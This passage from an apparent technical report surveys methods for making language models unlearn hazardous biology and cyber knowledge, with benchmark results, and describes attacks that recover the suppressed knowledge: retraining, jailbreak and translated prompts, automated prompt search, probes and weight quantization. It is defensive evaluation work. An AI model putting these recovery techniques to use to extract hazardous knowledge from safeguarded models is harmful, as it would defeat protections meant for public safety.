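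Each explanation also affects a safety case differently. If the model learned everything from the attacker's data, the claim that the unlearned model has no head start can still hold, even though the model ends up dangerous. If the model reconstructed the answer, unlearning the forbidden material more thoroughly won't help. Redundant copies and suppressors both give the attacker a head start, but they need different repairs. Developers have to remove the underlying knowledge when a suppressor is only hiding it, and every copy when the knowledge is stored redundantly.

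Several of these can happen in one model. An attacker's first few examples might weaken a suppressor, later ones might strengthen surviving copies, and the rest might teach the model details it never had. Recovery alone therefore doesn't prove redundancy. Comparing the model with one that never learned the subject, as Jain and colleagues did with their children's stories, at least shows how much of the recovery could come from the attacker's data.

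## Choosing a removal method

Most unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and separates the choice of how to change the weights from the choice of which weights to change. Developers can make these choices independently. Methods differ mostly in the forget penalty, L_forget, which can act on the model's output or on its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text.

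### Changing the output

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy (CE), a loss that is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. Gradient difference lowers it on the retain set and raises it on the forget set:

L = −CE(forget set) + CE(retain set).

Gradient difference sets no limit on how far it raises the loss on the material to be forgotten. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to make a model with 100 million parameters forget Korean and keep English. In 100 steps, the model's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to about 35. Guessing evenly among its roughly 256,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) would give a loss of about 12.5, so the model was giving the correct Korean tokens far less probability than even guessing would, which is different from lacking knowledge of Korean. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94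 to 5.08. Maximum entropy, a gentler method, trains the model toward even guessing and ended with losses of 12.4 on Korean and 4.99 on English.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the upward push but adds a brake:

L_forget = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p/p₀)).

NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent update by 2σ(β · log(p/p₀)), where p is the probability the model now gives the forget text, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as p falls, and β sets how sharply it shrinks. A simpler variant, SimNPO, drops p₀ and corrects for the length of the text.

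Negative preference optimization (NPO) is designed to limit damage to a model's other abilities, but the damage can still be serious. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then repeated part of the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B. After NPO, the Qwen model still scored 72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but solved essentially none of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A model treated with an activation-based method scored 76% on MMLU and 90% on GSM8K. A developer who checks only multiple-choice exams could easily miss the loss of maths ability.

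Other methods are designed to suppress knowledge by training the model to refuse, for example by making "I don't know" the most likely reply to questions about the forget set. Fan and colleagues found that after unlearning with one such method, ELM, 38% of free-form answers to WMDP questions still contained the correct answer, down from 70% before.

### Disrupting the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output alone and spoils what the later layers receive. Let h be the activations at a chosen layer and h₀ the original model's activations there. The loss is

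L = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

where u is a random vector and c sets its size. On hazardous text the activations move towards noise, and on other text they stay where they were.

In the early version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues used a more deliberate direction. They ran prompts such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing" through the original model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. This method, called CUT, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. To save memory, they changed only three neighbouring layers. If the network stores knowledge redundantly, any copies in later layers keep their weights and only receive scrambled input.

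Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, replaces the random target with a comparison:

L_forget = cos(h(forget text), h₀(forget text)).

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new activations away from the old direction. A related method, MLP breaking, does much the same to the outputs of the MLP blocks, and its penalty falls to zero once the old and new outputs are at right angles.

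How well these changes last depends on what the model is trained on next. Fan and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-14B on the forget set for 100 steps, and accuracy on WMDP rose from 32% to 79% after RMU and from 36% to 69% after NPO. Some of that increase may come from teaching the model the knowledge again rather than recovering it. When they instead fine-tuned for 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as maths and sentiment, accuracy stayed at 32–36% with RMU but rose to 53–70% with NPO. A provider that screens its customers' data, and whose customers fine-tune on ordinary tasks, would therefore do better with RMU. Neither method stops someone with a few hundred hazardous documents from raising accuracy again by retraining.

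### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) brings the attacker into the training. In outline, the developer minimises

L_retain(θ) + λ · average over attacks A of L_tamper(A(θ)),

where θ stands for the weights, A(θ) for the weights after a short simulated attack, and L_tamper is high when the attacked model has regained the knowledge. Training therefore looks for weights from which retraining makes poor progress. It is expensive because each update requires running attacks first, and it prepares the model only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

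Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations instead. An inner search finds the small change δ to the activations that best elicits the knowledge, and the outer step trains the model not to output it despite that change. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) applies the same idea to the weights, training the model so that the forgetting survives the worst small change to them.

Fan and colleagues found that TAR improved resistance to retraining, unrelated fine-tuning and adversarial prompts, but its free-form answers were markedly worse than RMU's. Adding LAT to RMU brought no consistent gain. They attribute this to the forget loss, which stayed irregular around the LAT model's weights but was smoother around TAR's. LAT also trains the model to withstand disturbed activations, not the weight changes that retraining makes.

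### Editing only some components

The developer can also confine any of the penalties above to chosen components by multiplying every other component's update by zero. *Mechanistic Unlearning*, by Guo and colleagues (2024), chooses components by studying how the model recalls a fact, and targets those that look it up. The paper reported that these edits resisted relearning better than edits placed by methods that only trace effects on the output.

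This approach depends on finding every lookup site that matters, which is hard because the knowledge is stored redundantly. Even knowing the right weights in advance gave only a partial advantage in the LACUNA experiments.

### Distilling into a new network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. Lee and colleagues used it for unlearning, and their first experiment shows why.

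Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English only, to represent a model that had perfectly unlearned Korean. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs closely matched the English-only model's in both languages. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the English-only model's outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model and the randomly initialised one had been trained to give the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from their starting weights.

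The developer can therefore unlearn the knowledge with any ordinary method, then distil the result into a fresh network. If the teacher is like the toy network whose suppressor hides ten intact copies of a fact, the student is trained only on outputs that don't reveal the fact. The copies exist only in the teacher's weights, which the student never receives, and nothing in the training rewards building new ones. This holds however many copies there were, and whether or not anybody had found them.

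Lee and colleagues tested this with Korean on the 100-million-parameter model, and with multiplication and division on a 300-million-parameter model. They retrained for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic, at ten learning rates, and counted the attacker's best result. The distilled models relearned far more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the model that had never learned the subject. The comparison with that last model gives direct evidence about the "no head start" claim, which most other tests of unlearning can't provide.

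A fresh student costs about as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs), damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_student = (1 − m) · θ_unlearned + m · s · N,

where N is random noise, s its scale and m the share of the old weights that the developer gives up. With m = 0 nothing changes, and with m = 1 and s = 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage gave more resistance and took longer to repair. At its strongest setting UNDO matched retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the compute, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

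There are several ways this could fail:

- *The teacher may leak.* The student copies whole probability distributions, which can carry traces of an answer that never comes out on top. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden operations and 62% on the permitted ones, against 1.3% and 80% for maximum entropy. RMU's student was also less resistant. A teacher that has unlearned from a few samples may still know corners of virology that the samples missed, and the student would learn those too.
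- *Partial damage may leave copies behind.* On Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues used m = 0.25 with no noise, which scales every weight to three quarters of its value. Each stored copy is then weaker, and only the distillation that follows can erase it.
- *The student also copies the premises.* If the teacher can still work an answer out from permitted knowledge, a good student can too.

The Gemma test is more realistic because it used WMDP, but its results were weaker. UNDO improved resistance in every configuration, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and rival methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general capability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original pretraining data. That may be right, but Korean is also much easier to separate from English than virology is from biology, and more distillation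 wouldn't change that.

### Changing what retraining restores slowly

Distillation replaces the weights, while two other recent methods edit the existing weights and try to make the edit hard to reverse. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) introduces CIR. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces minor component unlearning (MCU) and also analyses why CIR works.

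Xiao and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which they vary most. A few dominant directions carried most of the variation, with a long tail of minor ones. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions. Retraining then reversed those changes first, often by more than 90%, and left the minor directions much closer to where unlearning had put them. Their theory gives the share reversed along a direction with variance σ² after T steps as roughly

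1 − exp(−c·σ²·T),

for some constant c. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has undone 90% of the change along the first, it has undone about 2% along the second. The formula assumes small changes to the weights, and an attacker whose data resemble the forget set.

MCU subtracts the top K directions (including the average activation) before computing the forget loss, so that the push falls on what remains. CIR intervenes a step later, in the update itself. For a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, the usual update is the product of a and an error signal g. CIR removes the dominant directions from both:

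ΔW = −η · (filtered g)(filtered a)ᵀ,

with η as the step size. Ordinary text relies on the dominant directions too, which probably explains why CIR does so little damage elsewhere.

To test these methods, Xiao and colleagues retrained each unlearned model for up to 100 passes on 80% of the forgotten facts and measured accuracy on the other 20%. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The MMLU column is for the models that unlearned computer security.

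| Method | MMLU | Cyber, before → after retraining | Biology, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 60.6 | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
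| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 |

NPO's advantage over RMU in the 100-step test disappears under a longer attack, so rankings from short attacks may not hold for longer ones. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Without it, MCU lowered RMU's cyber score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Adding MCU to CIR helps further, but SAM does better than MCU on computer security and worse on biology.

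There is decent evidence that the choice of directions matters. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the top 32, the computer security score after retraining was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. They also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. MCU with CIR kept scores to 28.7% on computer security and 28.0% on biology. This is a stress test and not a realistic threat, because such an attacker could use the original model. Adding MCU also helped on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen model still reached 36.4% on computer security.

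The attack made 100 passes over a small dataset. The forget sets came from 203 cyber and 144 biology questions, with three short sentences each, so the attacker trained on fewer than 500 sentences for either subject. The held-out fifth contained about 41 cyber and 29 biology questions, so differences of two or three points between the best methods could easily be noise.

Both methods put the change where retraining is slow to undo it, but neither searches for stored copies or removes them, so in this report's terms they may be very durable suppression. That could support a claim of resistance within a budget. It gives little support to a claim of "no head start", because Xiao and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the facts.

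### Cutting the supporting facts

None of these methods prevents a model from reconstructing a removed fact from the facts it retains. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* with DUMIC, a method that treats the model's knowledge as a graph, where people and things are points and each fact is a line between two of them. To forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, the model must also lose enough other facts that no chain of remaining facts leads from Ron to Ginny.

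The method first searches for such chains by prompting the model for facts related to Ron, then for facts related to each name that comes up. It also checks the model's internal activations for names missing from its answers. A second language model discards chains that don't imply the target. Each remaining fact is given a weight equal to the first model's confidence in it, and a standard algorithm, minimum cut, finds the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. The developer then removes those facts and the target with any ordinary unlearning method.

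Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model links Ron to Arthur with confidence 0.9 and Arthur to Ginny with 0.6, and links Ron to Molly with 0.8 and Molly to Ginny with 0.5. Removing all four facts deletes links with a total confidence of 2.8. Removing only Ginny's two links breaks both chains between Ron and Ginny, and deletes links with a total confidence of 1.1.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Their main forgetting score is 0 if unlearning weakens no supporting chain and 1 if it breaks them all. On Qwen, using NPO plus a retain loss, unlearning the targets alone scored 0.56 and left 95% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Removing every supporting fact scored 0.95 but left only 61% unchanged, while the minimum cut scored 0.88 and left 89% unchanged. On Gemma, removing every supporting fact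 by gradient ascent wiped out the model's reasoning score. The minimum cut kept it at 0.70, down from 0.81 in the original model, but raised the forgetting score only from 0.55 to 0.69.

The search found at least one valid chain for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, though on Gemma it found only about half as many chains as a search of a graph built from the books. The method also weakens as the list of targets grows, with the average score on Qwen falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. A hazardous subject would involve far more facts than that, and nobody has a complete list of them. Using the model's confidence in a fact to measure the loss from removing it is also questionable for safety work, since confidence is a poor guide to how much legitimate users need the fact. The scores measure whether the links of a chain survive, so they are weak evidence of whether the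 facts would return after retraining.

### Comparing the options

| Method | What the developer needs | Reported cost to other abilities | Longest retraining in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, NPO | Forget and retain samples; roughly 100 steps | Free-form answers can collapse | NPO failed within 100 steps |
| RMU | The same | 12 points of MMLU for Xiao and colleagues; mild on Qwen2.5-14B | Held for 250 steps on unrelated tasks; failed within 100 on the forget set |
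| Circuit breaking | The same | Worse overall balance than RMU | Generally weaker than NPO over 100 steps |
| TAR | The same, plus simulated attacks throughout training | Marked loss in free-form answers | More resistant than RMU over 100 steps |
| RMU + LAT | The same, plus a search over activations | Little gain to set against any cost | No consistent gain over RMU |
| Distillation into a fresh network | A large unlabelled corpus; about the compute of a new model | Whatever the teacher lost | 500 steps on models of up to 300 million parameters, in its inventors' tests |
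| UNDO | A large unlabelled corpus; 60–80% of that compute at its strongest | 4.88% on MMLU for Gemma-2-2B | 500 steps on the same small models, in its inventors' tests |
| MLP breaking + CIR | Forget and retain samples | Under 1 point of MMLU | 100 passes over fewer than 500 sentences, with partial recovery, in a test by others |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | The same, plus an analysis of the activations | Under 1 point of MMLU | The same attack, with less recovery, in its inventors' tests |
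| DUMIC | A list of facts; about 80 seconds of search for each | Some loss of neighbouring facts and reasoning | Tested against inference instead |

MLP breaking with CIR looks like the best starting point for a developer who is adapting someone else's open-weight model and has neither its pretraining data nor the budget to train a new one. It takes little compute, appears to do little damage, and has passed an independent test. Adding SAM or MCU may help. The damage estimate needs checking, though, because it rests on MMLU and the loss on Wikipedia text. Models treated with NPO also scored respectably on MMLU but did poorly on maths problems.

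A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one should unlearn before distilling, as Lee and colleagues suggest, since most of the cost is already budgeted. For an open release, the strongest argument is for distillation into a fresh network, because it is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on finding every copy of the knowledge or withstanding more retraining than the attacker can do. But it is also among the least tested. Fan and colleagues did not include it among their twelve methods, and its best results come from models thousands of times smaller than those that would worry a regulator. An attacker with stolen or published weights could also train on far more than 8 million tokens.

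## Testing with prompts, probes and compression

A developer who has applied one of these methods can check the result before anyone retrains the model. Most of the checks need only a set of questions and modest computing power. An evaluator would start with plain questions, then try altered prompts and questions that take several steps, then examine the model's internal activations, and finally compress the model by rounding its weights. Any of these tests can show that knowledge has survived. Finding none is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because it only rules out the ways of recovering it that the evaluator tried.

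### Plain questions and lucky answers

The usual starting point is WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. It also found that three language models scored 50–55% when given only the four options, without the question.

A high score may therefore come largely from test-taking tricks, but a very low score is also odd. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on text from which they had filtered the relevant biology, and the models still scored about 40%. If an unlearned model scores 25%, it has probably lost more than its knowledge of virology. It may no longer process such questions properly, as one would expect from a method like RMU that turns activations into noise.

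O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions of the biology set. For one, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. Their unfiltered model's score fell from 53% on the full set to 43% on this version, and their filtered models' scores fell from 40–41% to 34–35%. The gap shrank from 12–13 points to about 9, so the full set had made filtering look more effective than it was. The repair may also remove too much. One deleted question is about an enzyme that influenza viruses use to replicate, and a model that knows the subject might recognise the true statement among the options without seeing the question.

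The other version hides the options from the model. The tester computes how likely the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question,

score(answer) = (1/T) · Σ log p(next token of the answer),

where T is the answer's length in tokens, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. This can't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", and dropping 197 of them left 1,076. The filtered models scored no better than chance here. The choice of version also affected which safeguard looked better: circuit breaking did slightly better on the 868 questions, and filtering on the 1,076. A safety case should report both.

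Asking each question more than once also helps, because models normally choose their words partly at random and a forgotten answer may appear only occasionally. In the keyword experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues also tried simple repeated sampling, which recovered 34% of the forgotten answers about news and 15% of those about Harry Potter.

### Rewording, worked examples and translation

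*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made testing beyond plain questions more systematic. It examined "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They had measured success by "familiarity", a score GPT-4 gave for how much the model's completions revealed about the books, and unlearning had lowered it by 77%.

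Familiarity stayed low when Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, but the original model also did poorly in those languages, so this was a weak test. Familiarity rose modestly with two jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. It also rose when the researchers added the opening lines of the first book or a general summary of the series.

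Changing the task made a bigger difference. The unlearned model did better than the original on short trivia questions and nearly as well on two-option questions. Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid words peculiar to the books, and the familiarity score rises when a model uses them. A model can answer "A" or "B" without using any of those words. Evaluators should include tasks that look different from the ones the developer used for unlearning.

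Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, ran similar tests on WMDP, with RMU and a gradient-ascent method called LLMU. They reworded questions as poems or without technical terms, translated them, or put five answered questions from an unrelated exam before each question. These examples contained none of the missing knowledge and only encouraged the model to answer. The examples and translation generally worked best.

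The largest reported accuracy gain, 1,750%, was a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on computer security, which is still below random guessing. On biology, the best prompt for each of four unlearned models raised scores from 3–19% to 21–37%.

Scores far below 25% mean that a model often gave no valid answer. Llama-3-8B after LLMU scored 3.0% on biology but was right on 59% of the questions it did answer, which implies that it answered only about 5% of them. With the questions in Hindi, it answered about 77% and got 49% of those right. Translation clearly made the model answer more often, but it is less clear that it restored much biology knowledge, since always choosing the longest option does almost as well on the English questions. Doshi and Stickland checked that the answers weren't random, but that check doesn't rule out test-taking tricks like this one.

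The prompts still left much of the models' biology knowledge undetected. When Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the same models on ordinary web text, biology scores returned to 66–73%, about where they had been before unlearning.

### Searching for a prompt that works

Testers can write only so many prompts by hand, so *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. A second language model writes variations on a question, using devices such as role-play or rules about the format of the reply. The program scores each variation by how much of the hidden answer it draws out, and the second model reworks the best ones, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question.

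They tried this on 100 WMDP biology questions, using versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct modified by six kinds of unlearning. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each approach succeeded.

| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" training, supervised | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| UNDIAL (copying its own outputs with the forbidden words made less likely) | 26 | 51 | 85 |
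| "I don't know" training, by preference | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| NPO | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | 21 | 24 | 31 |

These figures probably overstate how much knowledge was left. The attacking model is given the correct answer, and a question counts if just one prompt succeeds. A model with no knowledge of the subject, choosing at random on each prompt, would pick the right option at least once in ten prompts on 94% of questions. The natural comparison is the same search on a model that was never trained on the subject, but Rybak and colleagues don't report one alongside these results. The low figures are also ambiguous, because a model that still scores 31% after thousands of prompts may be choosing the same option whatever the prompt.

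Chance successes are less of a problem with free-form answers. Rybak and colleagues also tested models on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. REBEL extracted answers to 60% of 400 questions from a SimNPO model, compared with 2% when the questions were asked plainly. For an RMU model, the figures were 16.5% and 0.25%. The attacker still had access to the answers, and its prompts may have hinted at some of them. Even so, results from plain questions did not reliably predict how much REBEL would recover. With plain questions, NPO and SimNPO were within three points of each other on both question sets, yet REBEL recovered far more from NPO on WMDP and far more from SimNPO on TOFU.

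Measured accuracy depends heavily on how testers combine many attempts. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores each unlearning method by the accuracy of the most successful jailbreak in a varied set. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompt styles on all 1,273 biology questions, and the model guesses every time. The best single style would score about 27%. If the tester instead counted a question as correct whenever any of the 20 styles worked, the same model would score over 99%.

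### Questions that take several steps

A model may fail to state a fact and still use it in reasoning. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, test this with general facts and the Harry Potter books. One of their examples starts from the fact that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The question is on which continent he held citizenship, and the model has to supply France itself. They used six forms of reasoning, six unlearning methods and three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and measured forgetting as

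1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before).

On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO produced 72% forgetting on direct questions and 61% on chains like the one about Louis Joseph, but only 27% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Testers who tried only direct questions and chains would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

Some of these forms may measure more than memory. When a question rules out all the candidates but one, a model can sometimes answer by elimination without knowing the fact. After unlearning with a recent method called attention shifting, Llama's accuracy on the backward questions rose by 44%, and something other than forgetting must have caused that rise.

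Qian and colleagues then took questions that the models no longer answered and tried to recover the answers. On Llama after NPO, repeated sampling recovered 49% of the direct answers and 59% of the multi-step ones. Emphasising keywords recovered 31% and 34%. Multi-step answers were easier to recover for most methods, but this may not mean that indirect questions reach deeper knowledge, because some multi-step answers are easier to guess. There are far fewer continents than countries, so repeated sampling is more likely to produce the right continent by chance.

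If a model fails on all six forms, that is fairly good evidence that it can't use the fact under ordinary prompting, but the fact may still be in the weights. If the model does recover the answer, it may only have reconstructed it from other facts.

### Reading the activations

A probe tests for knowledge without relying on the model's answer. The tester runs questions with known answers through the model, records the activations h at one layer, and trains a small classifier on them:

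p(the proposed answer is right) = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are the numbers the classifier learns. The tester then tries the classifier on new questions. If it can tell right answers from wrong ones when the model can't, relevant information is reaching that layer but not the output.

Lynch and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of the Harry Potter model. On easy questions, where the wrong option was implausible, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On harder questions, the probes showed a small gap between the two models. The probes may have succeeded on easy questions partly by learning to recognize implausible answers, but the results still suggest that much of the knowledge remained in the model.

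A failed probe is much weaker evidence of removal, because a probe reads activations, not weights. If a method like RMU scrambles the input to a later layer that stores a fact, the layer doesn't retrieve the fact, so the probe can't find it even though the weights still hold it.

A linear probe can also miss information that is in the activations. Suppose two features can each be +1 or −1, and an answer is right when they match. No weighted sum of the two separates right answers from wrong ones, though a slightly more complex classifier would classify every case correctly. The tester may also have probed the wrong layer, or the activations at the wrong word in the question.

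Circuit breaking gives some indirect support for this worry. O'Brien and colleagues explain that it is meant to erase all linearly encoded information about harmful text, which is the kind a linear probe could read. Yet when they fine-tuned circuit-broken models on Wikipedia text, the models quickly regained the knowledge tested by the WMDP biology questions. The support is indirect because it compares this recovery with the method's aim, not with a measured probe result.

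### Rounding the weights

The compression mentioned earlier, called quantization, stores each weight less precisely. With N bits per weight, a simple version is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning changed one weight in that block from 3 to 5, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change survives. Developers tend to keep unlearning adjustments very small to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can easily erase them.

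In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested quantization on models that had been made to unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the keyword test.) With unlearning methods that include a retain penalty, the full-precision models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and the 4-bit versions kept 83%. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, and two more advanced 4-bit techniques gave much the same result as simple rounding.

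For comparison, they also tested a model that had never been trained on the target text. One test scored how closely a model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter books matched the original. After unlearning with one form of gradient ascent, a model scored 13, but its score rose to 76 when it was quantized to 4 bits, while the comparison model stayed at 14. Quantization only rounds the weights and teaches the model nothing new, so the knowledge must already have been there. A recovery like this is probably the most convincing evidence of remaining knowledge that any of the low-compute tests can give.

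The size of the effect varies. On questions about famous people, NPO's score rose only from 36 to 43, against 76 for the original model. Zhang and colleagues report that RMU failed too, but at full precision their RMU model also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep. Its partial recovery is therefore weak evidence about RMU when properly tuned.

Later methods resist quantization in some models and fail in others. Qian and colleagues measured the percentage of forgotten answers to direct questions that came back after quantization:

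| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 86 | 80 | 78 |
| NPO | 82 | 82 | 87 |
| Task vector (subtracting the weight changes that learning the text produces) | 39 | 66 | 57 |
| RMU | 59 | 28 | 18 |
| PALU (2026; makes the model uncertain at the start of an answer) | 4 | 51 | 0 |
| Attention shifting (2026) | 56 | 79 | 0 |

PALU did well on Llama, but the model kept only half of its score on a reasoning benchmark. A developer can't assume a method that survives quantization in one model will survive it in another. These experiments also used general facts and fiction, so a safety case about hazardous knowledge would need its own test at every precision people are likely to use.

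Other researchers have tried to make the changes to the weights large enough to survive quantization. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on only the parts of the network most involved in the forget set. With one form of gradient ascent, this cut the quantized model's score on Harry Potter questions from 34 to 5, but its score on a general trivia test fell to zero. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, called adapters, at learning rates at least ten times higher than usual. They then merged the adapters into the weights before quantization. In one of their Harry Potter tests, measured memory of the books stayed near zero after quantization to 4 bits. In another, the model kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain than with ordinary unlearning.

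Both approaches make the change bigger, but neither checks whether the knowledge has gone, and a large enough suppressor would also survive rounding.

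## Testing by retraining on other removed facts

Retraining is a much stronger attack than rounding the weights, but its results are harder to interpret because the model may relearn the missing knowledge from the retraining text. To rule that out, a tester needs text that can restore hidden knowledge but doesn't contain the answers.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) make a model unlearn many unrelated facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the rest. Knowing when Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

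### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger also give removal a formal meaning. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the World Health Organization, founded in 1948. Imagine a world where the year was 1949, and a developer there who trains a model and makes it unlearn the date. The fact is gone only if nobody could tell from the weights which world the model came from. The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess, since general knowledge already rules out a founding date in the Stone Age.

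This is stricter than requiring the model not to answer, because unlearning can itself leave a trace of the answer. Gradient difference can push the right answer's probability well below chance, and an attacker could then look for the option to which the model gives an unusually low probability. A method that trains the model on the three wrong options may also make the fourth stand out.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, since that would mean training many models in worlds with different answers, but an attacker's success sets a minimum. With four equally likely options, each answer carries 2 bits. By Fano's inequality, an attacker who gets 60% right has at least 0.4 bits per question on average. For an attacker who gets 25% right, the minimum is zero, but the weights may still hold information that this attacker couldn't extract.

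### Splitting the forget set

The developer randomly divides the facts into two groups, T and V, and unlearns both. The attacker receives the unlearned model and the facts in T, and trains the model on those facts. The tester then measures the model's accuracy on V. If unlearning hid all the facts in much the same way, training that makes T accessible again should also make V accessible. Because T doesn't contain the answers to V, the attacker can train for much longer than in tests that have to stop early to avoid teaching the answers.

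Deeb and Roger used four sets of questions:

- *Years* asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- *MMLU* uses the academic exam of that name, with its subjects sorted into ten categories that share little information. Four categories went into T, one into V, and the other five served as the retain set.
- *WMDP-Deduped* keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and computer security questions in WMDP, after aggressive filtering for overlap.
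- *Random Birthdays* gives invented people random years of birth. No model could know these, so Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning.

Each set had five parts of 157 questions, four for T (628 questions) and one for V. The researchers ran each test twice with different choices of V, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on random incorrect answers. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a method couldn't succeed by suppressing only one format.

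Their main measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. This doesn't seem to be because the unlearning was too gentle, since retraining still restored most of the accuracy on *Years* after RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%.

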